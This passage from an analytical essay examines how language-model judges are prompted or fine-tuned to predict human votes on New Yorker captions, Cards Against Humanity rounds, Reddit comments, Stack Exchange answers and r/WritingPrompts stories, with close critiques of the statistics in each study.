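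*Anamnesis*, a later experiment, gives persona prompting a somewhat better chance of working by replacing the one-line persona with a life story several paragraphs long. A language model wrote these stories in answer to questions from an interview project about American lives. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged captions from 49 contests, making 20 choices for each. The majority of its choices matched the human favourite in 29 contests (59.2%) with life stories and 25 (51.0%) with short demographic descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average share of choices going to the human favourite, a more sensitive measure, rose from 52.0% with demographic descriptions to 59.8% with life stories, with a 95% interval for the gain of 3.2 to 12.8 points.

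Personas may help a little when they are detailed enough. But the interview project covers Americans in general, not people who rate New Yorker captions. If stories about a broad public bring a model's judgments closer to this crowd's, part of what the model lacked may have been knowledge of what people in general find funny.

### Fine-tuning and the five experts

Fine-tuning worked far better than personas. For each of the 279 training cartoons, Zhou and colleagues made ten pairs of captions with a wide gap in the crowd's ranking and ten with a narrower gap, for 5,580 pairs in all. They trained GPT-4o to pick the caption that the crowd had ranked higher, then compared the fine-tuned model with five experts on the contest, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts.

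| Judge | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% ± 1.5 | 53.9% ± 1.6 |
| o1, prompted | 69% ± 1.5 | 58% ± 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4% ± 1.3 | 59.7% ± 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 82.4% ± 1.2 | 63.2% ± 1.5 |
| Experts, average | 78% ± 2.6 | 61.6% ± 3.0 |
| Experts, majority vote | 84% ± 5.2 | 66% ± 6.8 |
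| Best expert | 85.3% ± 2.9 | 68% ± 3.8 |

The ± values are consistent with standard errors if the models judged about 1,000 pairs of each kind. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score by 15.1 points on the wide-gap pairs, roughly eight times the standard error of the difference, and by 9.3 points on the narrower ones. These gains are real, although the 67.3% starting point is below GPT-4o's score in the earlier tests. Most of the improvement came from training on the votes, since the version trained without explanations reached 79.4%.

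Zhou and colleagues report the comparison with the experts much less consistently. In a table caption, they write that their model outperforms the best expert, but in the table itself and the main text, the model is behind by about three points on the wide-gap pairs and five on the narrower ones. Elsewhere they give expert performance as 90%, which matches none of these results. The best expert was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest and co-authored the paper.

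Chance could explain each difference between the fine-tuned model's score and an expert's on the wide-gap pairs, so "about as good as the experts" is a fair description of the scores. But the experts took a different test. Each was supposed to judge 50 pairs of each kind, comparing captions ranked 1st and 1000th, or 30th and 300th. Mankoff's 85.3% isn't a possible score on 50 pairs, because 42 correct answers make 84% and 43 make 86%. It would fit 128 out of 150, so he may have judged more pairs than the others. The experts also saw the drawings, while the model read descriptions, and they gave their own opinions, while the model had learned to predict the crowd's preferences.

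### Whether the trouble is taste

Zhou and colleagues suspect, mostly by elimination, that GPT-4o doesn't share the voters' taste. Better descriptions and explanations left a gap that training on the votes largely closed, so they reason that the gap must have been a difference in taste.

However, fine-tuning can close a gap for other reasons. Language models often favour an option because of its position in a list, and training on thousands of pairs would correct this bias. If position alone decided one answer in five, a judge that was otherwise right 82.4% of the time would score about 76%, because it would be right only half the time on that fifth of the pairs. Swapping the two captions and asking again would show how much of GPT-4o's deficit comes from this bias.

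A more important possibility is that GPT-4o learned from the votes to recognise captions that are good by anyone's standards. The crowd may favour captions that are short, fit the drawing and save the surprise for the end, but so might most other people. A model that learned these preferences would agree more often with the contest's raters and also with people who had never read the magazine. Its improvement would then be evidence that it judged captions poorly before training, not that it had learned the crowd's particular taste.

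Two experts chosen at random agreed with each other on 77% of the wide-gap pairs and 68% of the narrower ones. If their mistakes about what the crowd liked had been independent, they would have agreed on about 66% and 53%. So the experts tended to disagree with the crowd on the same captions. They may share a professional taste, but this would also happen if some pairs were hard for everyone or if the crowd's ranking was unreliable for some captions.

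The same reasoning suggests an easy test of GPT-4o before its fine-tuning. Researchers could check whether it disagreed with the crowd on the same pairs as the experts did. If it did so more often than the difficulty of the pairs would predict, its choices would reflect a taste that some people have. If its disagreements were random and changed with the order of the captions, error would be the better explanation.

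Researchers could also vary whether the prompt asks which caption people found funnier or which caption is funnier, but caption prompts often mix the two questions. The prompt used by Deshpande and colleagues tells the model to select the caption it thinks "humans found funnier", then ends by asking which of the two "is funnier".

### Training on one audience and testing on another

Researchers could directly separate general quality from one crowd's taste by training a judge on one audience and testing it on another. They could show the same captions to the contest's raters and to a paid sample of American adults, collecting the same number of ratings per caption from each group. They would then train one judge on each group's votes and test both judges against both groups' votes on captions for new cartoons.

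If the judge trained on the contest's raters agreed with them on 82% of pairs and with the public on 80%, it would have learned mostly general quality. If it agreed with the public on only 66%, it might have learned the raters' taste, but the public could also be harder to predict because its members disagree more. A second judge, trained on the public, can separate these explanations. If it agreed with the public on 80% of pairs and with the raters on only 66%, each judge would have learned something specific to its own audience. Pairs on which the two audiences chose different captions would be the most informative, since a judge of general quality could not match both.

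None of the caption studies described here ran this experiment, but data from a second audience, the magazine's editors, are already available. Spangher and colleagues assembled finalists and crowd favourites from the same contests, so a judge trained only on the crowd's votes could be tested on the editors' choices, with the punctuation removed from the captions.

Evidence about audiences outside the magazine is limited. Besides the Prolific workers, who scored 61%, Vural and colleagues tested 21 people who were not caption experts. They chose the crowd's favourite in 54.7% of the wide-gap pairs and 52.3% of the narrower ones, hardly better than guessing. These results don't establish that outsiders have different tastes from the crowd, or that the fine-tuned GPT-4o learned something peculiar to the contest.

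But one person's choices are a poor guide to a group's. The crowd's ranking averages hundreds or thousands of ratings, so even a regular on the website might often disagree with it. The five experts averaged 78% individually and reached 84% when they voted. A large group of outsiders might improve by much more. The fair comparison is between the outsiders' majority and the crowd's ranking, on pairs where both have enough votes.

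### Caption scores in 2026

Vural and colleagues also tested newer models on both kinds of pairs from Zhou and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 69.1% on the wide-gap pairs and 54.6% on the narrower ones. The smaller o4-mini scored 60.2% and 51.4%, and DeepSeek-R1, working from written descriptions, scored 56.9% and 47.1%. None came close to the older, fine-tuned GPT-4o, so better general reasoning had not made up for the lack of vote data. Most of the scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 350, which implies a margin of error of about five points either way, so none of these newer models was clearly better than guessing on the narrower pairs.

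Vural and colleagues also trained their own models, and the gains varied widely with the caption pairs used. They started from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that can read images. Training raised the largest version's score from 55.6% to 76.1% on the ranking pairs of Hessel and colleagues. On the pairs of Zhou and colleagues, the same training raised it from 53.7% to 62.6% with the wide gap, but only from 50.3% to 50.9% with the narrower one. All three sets come from the same contest, but the first includes finalists, which may differ from the other captions in ways that have little to do with the crowd, such as meeting the editors' standards or following the magazine's punctuation.

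*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, includes a harder version of the task. It notes that GPT-4 Turbo scored about 70% on caption pairs. Its version asks the model to pick out a top-ten caption from a set whose other captions ranked 1000–1009, so the model has to rule out several weak captions instead of one.

These studies don't include the leading models at the end of 2026. If one of those models scored much higher on captions, the result would need careful interpretation, because the contest's ratings are public and the model may have been trained on them. Vural and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern about o3. OpenAI's partnership with Condé Nast, The New Yorker's publisher, may have given its models more exposure to the magazine's style, though not necessarily to the captions.

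### Do models have a sense of humour of their own?

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that models have preferences of their own. It uses records from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately offensive party game in which a player picks the funniest of ten white cards to fill the blank in a black card. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each played the same 4,947 rounds twice, with the white cards in a different order the second time.

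The models picked the player's card in 13% to 18% of rounds, where guessing would score 10%. Choosing from ten cards is much harder than choosing between two captions, so these figures can't be compared directly with the caption scores. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to longer lists by making each option's chance of winning proportional to e raised to its score. Under that formula, a judge that preferred the player's card to each of nine rivals 57% of the time would pick it from all ten about 13% of the time, and a judge that preferred it 66% of the time would pick it about 18% of the time. The models' performance is therefore roughly in line with that of prompted models on wide-gap captions.

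The target is also one player's choice in each round, and the records don't show how often two players would agree. To get a rough idea of what was achievable, Fettach and colleagues built two simple predictors from 84,110 other rounds. One ignored the black card and picked the white card that players had chosen most often in those rounds. It scored 19.1%, better than all five advanced language models, because it used a record of what these particular players liked, which the models lacked. The other predictor, which was more elaborate and took account of both cards, reached only 19.8%. The first predictor might do worse with other players, but Fettach and colleagues did not test that.

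The models agreed with one another far more than with the players. Any two picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds. A shared preference for certain positions in the list can't explain this, because Fettach and colleagues compared answers from different shuffles. Two models that both favoured whichever card came third would usually have picked different cards. Random mistakes about what players found funny would not have matched so often.

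The models' shared taste is partly a preference for certain subjects. Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek chose cards about bodily functions 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for the players. They also chose more sexual cards than the players, while GPT-5.2 chose fewer. All five avoided politics and identity, choosing political or social cards 6% to 8% of the time, compared with 14% for the players. Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models less willing to choose some of the transgressive jokes that people play the game for. The difference appeared even though the prompt told the models that it was only a game and that political incorrectness was fine.

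This supports half of what Zhou and colleagues proposed. Models can have fairly stable preferences about jokes that differ from a human crowd's, at least for these models and this kind of humour. It doesn't establish that such preferences caused GPT-4o's errors on captions, which are milder and depend on a drawing. The models were also not perfectly consistent, as each repeated its choice in only 50% to 63% of rounds when the cards changed position.

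Fettach and colleagues also tested whether the models matched some groups' taste better than others', grouping players by self-reported gender, sexual orientation, race, politics and location. They found no clear differences, but with 824 identifiable players, the test could have missed moderate ones. It also measured only how well the models' existing choices suited each group, not whether the groups preferred different cards. The researchers suggest that the match might vary more between players who like different styles of humour than between demographic groups.

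## Predicting the votes of online communities

The New Yorker ratings come from a single crowd, but online forums contain thousands of communities with much the same voting systems. Researchers can therefore test whether a judge that has learned one community's votes must learn from scratch to predict another's. Most of this work uses Reddit, which is divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and regulars. Each member can give a comment one upvote or one downvote, and the comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

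### How votes become training data

A forum archive contains scores, but a reward model usually trains on pairs, so researchers have to decide which comments to compare. The simplest rule is to take two replies to the same post and treat the higher-scoring one as preferred. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *WorldPM* with Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. If the asker had accepted an answer, the researchers counted that as one more upvote.

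This rule favours early replies, because readers have longer to see them and vote. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this by keeping a pair only when the later comment had at least twice as many votes as the earlier one. If a comment from 9 a.m. has 40 votes and one from noon has 15, they discard the pair, because the morning comment had a three-hour start. If the noon comment has 90 votes, more than double despite the later start, they keep the pair.

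With this correction, the first comment in a thread can only lose a pair and the last can only win one. If people who reply quickly tend to make jokes, the judge may learn that the community dislikes jokes even if it doesn't.

A Reddit comment's score also depends on how many people saw it. The score is a total, whereas a New Yorker caption is ranked by its average rating, which doesn't rise just because more people see it. If 1,000 members see a comment and upvotes exceed downvotes by 3% of viewers, it scores 30. A comment in a quieter thread that 200 members see, with a margin of 10%, scores only 20, although the people who saw it liked it more.

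Researchers may also train on one crowd's votes and then ask a different crowd to judge the results. Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, trained a model to write supportive replies using votes from r/SuicideWatch, a forum where people in crisis seek help from peers. They paired comments in the top 2% by score with comments in the bottom 15%, with at least 15 points between the two scores. Paid workers from outside the forum then rated the results, but the forum's members were not asked which replies they preferred. On a five-point scale for empathy, the workers gave the forum's own comments an average of 2.9 and the trained model's replies 4.4. Kim and colleagues used these ratings for another round of training, so the final model learned from both the forum's votes and the outsiders' ratings.

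### Early votes and herding

Voters on a forum can usually see how others have voted. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how seeing other people's choices affects popularity. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and could also see how often others in their world had already downloaded each song.

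The worlds had the same songs and interchangeable audiences, so their charts would have been similar if people had chosen independently. Instead, a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that did choose independently. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds of each experiment than in the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity, although its participants also came from different parts of the recruiting site.

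Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. A judge trained on one world's downloads would therefore learn a mixture of the audience's taste and that world's history.

In a later experiment, *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) measured the effect of a single vote by randomly altering the starting ratings of some comments on a news site similar to Reddit. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, and that an artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment favourably. It also made the comment 30% more likely to end up with a very high rating. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, puts the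 average rise in the final score at 25%. Artificial downvotes had no comparable lasting effect, because later voters corrected them. The effect of upvotes also varied by topic, so it may distort some communities' voting records more than others'.

The effects are somewhat different on Reddit itself. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment in which one random upvote raised a post's score four days later by 11%. One downvote lowered the final score by 5% and nearly halved the chance of a very high score. Reddit uses votes to decide which posts to show prominently, so a post that gets an early downvote may never reach the people who would have upvoted it.

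How much this harms a judge depends on whether the luck is related to the text. If a random early upvote lifts one of two equally good comments, nothing in their wording predicts which one, and the error tends to average out over many training pairs. It still lowers the best possible test score, because some of the "correct" answers are due to chance. An average boost of 25% would rarely double a comment's votes by itself, as Kumar and colleagues' rule requires, though a few comments may gain far more than the average.

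Luck is more harmful when it is correlated with a style of writing. If short jokes tend to appear early in a thread and collect the first votes, a judge will overestimate how much the community likes short jokes. More votes of the same kind would not correct the error, and testing the judge on the same forum's votes would not reveal it.

### Fifteen Reddit communities

For *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits covering games, science, questions and answers, advice and politics. Half of those from each subreddit scored in its top 5%, and the other half scored below its 70th percentile. A judge had to tell the two groups apart. Because Goyal and colleagues compared scores across a whole subreddit, some of the "valued" comments may be in the top group because they were posted in busy threads.

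Of the four kinds of judge tested, prompted models did worst. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.58 when given only the comment. Adding a description of the community and the message that the comment answered raised this to 0.62, the best prompted result. Asking the models to reason first did not help. Two small language models, each with about 4 billion parameters, reached 0.64 and 0.65 after fine-tuning on the votes, and 0.70 and 0.71 with the same added context. Logistic regression and XGBoost, two simpler classifiers that used measured features of a comment, such as politeness and reading ease, scored between 0.65 and 0.69. The best judge, at 0.74, was ModernBERT, an encoder, which turns text into numbers for a classifier and doesn't generate text. Scoring comments only on being non-toxic gave 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

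With the simplest prompts, the general-purpose models missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that it often rejected short, witty or profane comments that members had liked. It also approved comments that sounded authoritative but failed the standards of expert communities such as r/AskHistorians.

The 80% figure also reflects how the question was worded. The prompt asked whether a comment would reach the top 5% of upvotes, but half of the test comments had done so. A model that took the question literally would answer yes for about one comment in twenty and miss most of the valued ones, even if it ranked comments well. Prompts that asked for reasoning or supplied a list of basic human values cut the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points, but GPT-4o's AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.60. The models answered yes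 more often without getting much better at distinguishing valued comments from the rest.

The comparison of AUROC scores has a similar problem, because the prompted models only labeled comments "HIGH" or "LOW", while the encoders gave each comment a score. When a judge gives two comments the same label, the pair counts as a tie and earns half a point, so a judge that rarely labels comments "HIGH" produces many ties.

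A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an encoder's scores for valued and less-valued comments follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.74 puts their centres about 0.91 standard deviations apart. Now replace the scores with yes-or-no labels, and set the cutoff so high that only 20% of valued comments get a yes. About 4% of the others will get one too, and the AUROC becomes

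(1 + 0.20 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.58.

The encoder would rank comments exactly as before, but its measured score would fall to GPT-4o's. The format of the answers could therefore account for much of the gap, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4o ranks comments as well as the encoder. Asking the prompted models for a probability would show how much of the gap comes from the format.

The small language models were also supposed to answer only with labels, which would make their lead over the prompted models more convincing, but their reported results don't fit that. F1 combines the share of valued comments that a judge finds with the share of its picks that are right. On an evenly split test, yes-or-no labels with an AUROC of 0.71 imply an F1 of at least 0.59, but Goyal and colleagues report 0.49. They may have calculated the AUROC from the models' internal probabilities, in which case the small models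 had the same advantage as the encoders.

All of the comments date from May 2016 to February 2017. The trained judges were trained and tested on comments from the same nine months, whereas a prompted model had to rely on what it had learned about each subreddit from any period. The communities' tastes may have changed since then, so a judge trained on these votes might do worse on the same subreddits today.

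### Pooled against local training

Goyal and colleagues also trained some judges on all 15 communities together and others on one community at a time. Training on a single community helped only a little, though it should have helped a great deal if each community had its own taste.

| Judge | Pooled training | Local training (average ± spread between communities) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |
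| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 ± 0.04 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude from these figures that a single model of quality is not enough. But local training raised the AUROC of the two encoders, BERT and ModernBERT, by only 0.01. The researchers describe this gain as 0.01 to 0.02, but even the larger figure is well within the spread between communities.

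That spread is only a rough guide to whether the gain is real, because some communities are harder to predict than others however a judge is trained. The right test is to subtract the pooled score from the local score within each community and see whether the differences are consistently positive. Goyal and colleagues don't report those differences. With 15 communities and a spread of 0.04, the standard error of the local average is about 0.01, the same size as the encoders' gain. The result is therefore consistent with either a small benefit from local training or no benefit.

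The similar results of the local and pooled encoders don't show that the communities share a taste, partly because the local encoders had much less data. After a fifth of the comments were set aside for testing, each local encoder had about 4,000 to learn from, while the pooled encoder had about 60,000. Extra data normally helps, so the pooled encoder should have done better if comments from other communities were as useful as comments from the same one. The local encoders kept up, which suggests that a community's own votes are more useful per comment, although the encoders may also have had little to gain beyond 4,000 examples.

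The pooled encoder may also have learned the different preferences of several communities. It can often infer a comment's forum from its words and then apply that forum's standard. For example, a comment about mortgages probably comes from the personal finance forum. A single model can therefore apply different standards to the 15 communities.

The logistic regression result supports this explanation. Logistic regression gives each feature of the text one fixed weight, so in a pooled model polite language can't count for a comment in one community and against it in another. Logistic regression gained the most from local training, at 0.04. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and the encoders gained only about 0.01. In these models, a feature's effect can depend on the rest of the comment.

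Goyal and colleagues provide some direct evidence that tastes differ between communities. They estimated how far each group of features pushed XGBoost's predictions towards "valued". Polite and supportive language had an average effect of +0.12 in the advice communities, the largest of any feature there, but −0.06 in gaming and −0.05 in science. Talking about oneself also had a positive effect in advice (+0.10) and a negative one in science (−0.07). These averages mix comments that contain a lot of the feature with comments that contain little, so they are only a rough guide to its effect. Communities on the same topic also tended to rank the features in a similar order. Some of the variation may therefore be between kinds of forum, and a judge trained on one advice community might work reasonably well on another.

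Swapping audiences, as in the experiment suggested for captions, would measure this more directly. Researchers could train a judge on 4,000 comments from r/AskHistorians and test it on r/2007scape, a gaming community, then do the same for every other pair of communities, always with the same amount of training data and no votes from the test community. If the judges did much worse on other communities than on their own, the near-tie between pooled and local training would suggest that large models are good at inferring which community they are judging for.

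### Thousands of communities

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covered far more communities, with 12,149 test questions from 6,919 subreddits. Lin and Wei gave each model a profile of a community, written by another language model from the community's popular posts and comments, and set four tasks. The model had to choose the comment that the community had voted highest, estimate how the votes were divided among the comments, write a reply in the community's style, and identify which community had produced a given set of votes.

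DeepSeek-V3 did best of the 17 models on the choosing task, with 40.3% correct. There were about four options on average, so guessing would score roughly 25%. Picking the right option out of four 40% of the time corresponds to preferring it to each rival about 67% of the time, by the same formula that converts choices among many cards into choices between two. That is close to the prompted GPT-4o's score on wide-gap captions, and these models were not trained on the votes either.

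A model can evidently recognise which subreddit a thread comes from and still be poor at predicting which comment its members liked. When asked to identify the community, DeepSeek-V3 was right 82% of the time and GPT-4o 84%. When Lin and Wei removed the votes and left only the text, the models kept 94% and 92% of their accuracy, respectively, so they were recognising communities by topic and wording.

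Lin and Wei needed to know how votes were actually divided to grade the estimates, but Reddit gives only a comment's net score. They point out that a score of 5 could come from 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, where most voters liked the comment, or from 100 and 95, where voters were almost evenly split.

Reddit does publish the percentage of upvotes for the post that started the thread, and Lin and Wei used it to estimate the missing counts. A net score s and an upvote ratio r are enough to fix the counts only if the comment has the same ratio as its post, so the method appears to assume this. The total number of votes is then

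votes = s / (2r − 1).

A comment with a net score of 10 would have 12.5 votes under a post with 90% upvotes, and 50 votes under a post with 60%. Lin and Wei then add some imaginary votes in the same ratio, which stops comments with very few votes from producing extreme results. Finally, they divide each comment's estimated upvotes by the total for all the options.

Giving every comment its post's ratio makes a comment that splits the members look the same as one that nearly everyone mildly likes, which removes the disagreement that the task is meant to measure. The resulting shares are also shares of upvotes, not of people. Members can upvote several comments, so one with 40% of the upvotes might have the approval of almost everyone who voted. The 40.3% on the choosing task is more reliable, because within a thread the estimated upvotes put comments in the same order as their net scores.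 On the estimating task, the best model's ranking of the options had a correlation of 0.17 with the estimated ranking, so it put about 58% of pairs in the right order.

Models also did worse on communities with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei attribute this to there being less data about them, which is plausible, since a model has probably read less from a small forum. But threads in small communities also get fewer votes, so chance decides more of the "correct" answers, as it does far down the caption rankings. Comparing large and small communities on threads with similar numbers of votes would separate the two explanations. The benchmark also averages fewer than two questions per community, which is too few to show how well a judge fits any one of them.

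### Giving the model the community's name

Kumar and colleagues tried something between pooled and local training. They trained one model on almost 1.4 million pairs from 187 subreddits, putting the subreddit's name before each question so that the model could learn a different standard for each community. They used Llama 2, a small open model that is now very dated, so their scores matter less than how much the name changed them.

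They trained reward models with and without the community's name. They also trained models to write answers, again with and without the name, and asked GPT-4 which answer would get more upvotes in that community.

| Topic | Reward model without name | Reward model with name | How often GPT-4 chose the answer written with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
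| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% |

Including the community's name raised the reward models' pairwise accuracy in all five cases, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. The gains were larger for politics and gender, where one would expect communities to disagree, than for science and finance, but all were very small. If communities often reversed each other's verdicts on similar comments, leaving out the name should have reduced accuracy more.

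The question itself may have revealed the community, as with the pooled encoder. Kumar and colleagues found evidence of this in the written answers. They trained a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question, and the subreddit's name helped less when the classifier was more confident. The relationship was weak but statistically significant (p = 0.004). The name is most useful when a question could have come from several communities, and most questions in the data may not be that ambiguous.

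The name made more difference to the written answers, but GPT-4 judged most of those comparisons, and prompted models have predicted Reddit votes poorly. Kumar and colleagues therefore also asked people to predict which answer would get more upvotes, using questions from eight subreddits. Of these annotators, 58% visited the subreddit at least occasionally. The annotators chose the answer written with the name 46.5% of the time and the one written without it 37.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% against 27.6%. Results for history were mixed, despite GPT-4's strong preference there.

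Kumar and colleagues also gave the writing model the wrong community's name, chosen at random from the same topic. GPT-4 preferred the answer written with the right name 52% of the time in finance and 59% of the time in politics. The writing model had learned something specific to each community, though often not enough to change which answer won.

### Fifteen million votes from Stack Exchange

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, hoped instead that a model could learn a "unified representation of human preferences" from enough forum votes. They trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange.

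They first compared forums by training a smaller model on 800,000 pairs from each and testing it on choices that members of the public had made between chatbot answers. The model trained on Stack Exchange agreed with 62.8% of those choices, compared with 60.2% for Quora, another question-and-answer site, and 55.1% for Reddit. A model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics site did as well as the one trained on all subjects, scoring 62.9%.

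The evidence from Wang and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that human preferences are "domain-agnostic". Changing the subject within Stack Exchange made little difference, but its sites share the same software and similar rules about what makes a good answer. Switching to a different forum, Reddit, made much more difference. A preference for clear, complete and on-topic answers, which many crowds share, may be what carried over from mathematics. The test can't detect a taste peculiar to mathematicians, because nobody checked whether the model trained on everything predicted the mathematicians' own votes just as well.

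Another of their results is relevant to herding. They sorted the training pairs by difference in score and found that training on pairs one or two votes apart worked about as well as training on pairs at least 11 votes apart, with accuracies of 63.1% and 62.5% on the same test. A one-vote gap could easily be luck. The result is consistent with luck mostly averaging out in training, but it doesn't rule out a bias that affects small and large gaps alike.

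With more training data, the models improved steadily at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. On questions with correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, the largest model improved steadily while the smallest did not. But on tests of subjective preference, extra data soon stopped helping and sometimes made the models worse, whether the preferences came from members of the public, trained annotators or GPT-4.

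Wang and colleagues trace part of this to style. The public and GPT-4 tended to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, and the reward models relied less on length as they saw more votes. Early in training, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. Further training mostly improved its performance when the preferred answer was shorter. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model beat the middle-sized one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help.

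They regard the remaining preferences as a source of error in the tests, and suggest relying less on a few people's judgments. A developer who wants to match a particular crowd wants the judge to learn those preferences. If Stack Exchange's voters like concise answers and another group likes long ones, the judge will learn more about Stack Exchange's preferences from another million of its votes.

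The forum votes were still useful as a starting point. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, with and without training it on Stack Exchange first. The earlier training raised the model's agreement with the public's choices from 64.8% to 66.7%. It added less when they fine-tuned on about 800,000 comparisons instead, raising agreement from 68.1% to 68.9%. This pattern fits Mukherjee and colleagues' proposal to learn shared features from everyone's votes, then learn how much each group weights those features from its own votes. Votes from elsewhere help most when a developer has few votes from the people the judge is meant to serve. Even so, the model fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons did better without Stack Exchange training than the model fine-tuned on 7,000 did with it.

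## Why a judge's stated reasons can part from the vote

Asking GPT-4o to reason first did not make it better at predicting Reddit votes, and explanations by o1-preview raised its accuracy on New Yorker captions by only three points. These results don't settle whether reasoning makes predictions worse, because the judges had not learned the crowd's votes and could only reason from general standards. A better test would be to train a model on one crowd's votes and compare its verdicts with and without written reasons.

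### Judging stories on r/WritingPrompts

On the subreddit r/WritingPrompts, members post story ideas, others reply with stories, and readers vote on the replies. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) turned the subreddit's archive into *LitBench*, a set of paired stories written for the same prompt. The judge has to pick the story in each pair with more upvotes.

The researchers kept stories that had at least 10 upvotes and 50 words, and dropped very long ones. They paired two stories only if their upvotes differed by at least 25% and the story posted later had more, so the winner could not have won by having more time to collect votes. The winner was still the longer story in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 2,480 test pairs, all from 2023 or later, and 43,827 training pairs from earlier years.

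The filters made a large difference. A small judge levelled off at 65% on the test when its training pairs weren't controlled for timing. When they were controlled for timing but not length, it levelled off at 70% and mostly picked the longer story. Both of those training sets were at least nine times as large as the filtered one.

| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten prompted models | 73% |
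| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Best reward model trained on the votes | 78% |
| Generative judge trained to answer only A or B | 78% |
| Generative judge trained to write a chain of thought first | 72% |

With this many pairs, each score has a margin of error of a little under two points, so chance does not explain why the judge did worse when it gave reasons. The trained judges had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, but the best of them beat every prompted model, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

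Fein and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the judge learned to reason by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which agrees with the voters on only 70% of pairs. A judge that learned to read stories as GPT-4.1 does would probably score about as well as GPT-4.1, and this one scored 72%. Imitation also rewards a model for reproducing every word of an explanation, and the verdict is only a single letter at the end. Among judges that wrote reasons, larger models did better than smaller ones and reached 74%, whereas size made little difference to judges that answered directly.

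The prompted models don't help settle the matter, because all of them had to give reasons before answering. Their tasks also differed. Some prompts listed qualities such as imagery and tension and had the model choose the better story, while others had it predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. The researchers kept whichever prompt worked best for each family of models, so a score of 73% could reflect either judgments of quality or predictions of upvotes.

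Most features of the judges' explanations had almost no relation to whether their verdicts were right. However, judges were correct about 15 points more often when they discussed the plot.

### The same judge with a different audience

Fein and colleagues then tested their judge, a reward model trained on Reddit votes, on people outside Reddit. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge ranked them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 people from a group of 46 American and British crowd workers compared the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked. They chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, gives the figures as 56.4% and 43.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge on the Reddit pairs, did no better than chance with these workers.

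The 57% isn't directly comparable with the judge's 78% on Reddit, because the 57% counts individual choices, while a Reddit score combines many votes. If 56.4% of workers preferred the judge's favourite in every pair, a majority of eleven workers would prefer it about 67% of the time. But these pairs should have been easy, since the judge was comparing the best of 64 stories with the worst. It did better on Reddit, even though the vote counts in a pair there might differ by only a quarter.

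The judge had evidently learned something that these workers also liked, but much of its learning did not carry over. It is unclear whether the audience or the writing was responsible, because both changed. The judge had trained on stories by Reddit members, while the workers read stories by AI models. Asking the workers to compare the original Reddit stories would separate the two explanations.

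Fein and colleagues also tested the judge on five sets of writing comparisons from other researchers, which consist largely of edited drafts and AI-written text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. These results would disappoint a developer who wanted a general judge of fiction, but they matter much less to one who wants to match r/WritingPrompts. They are still a reason not to use the judge to select AI-written stories, as a verifier would.

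### Splitting a preference into three parts

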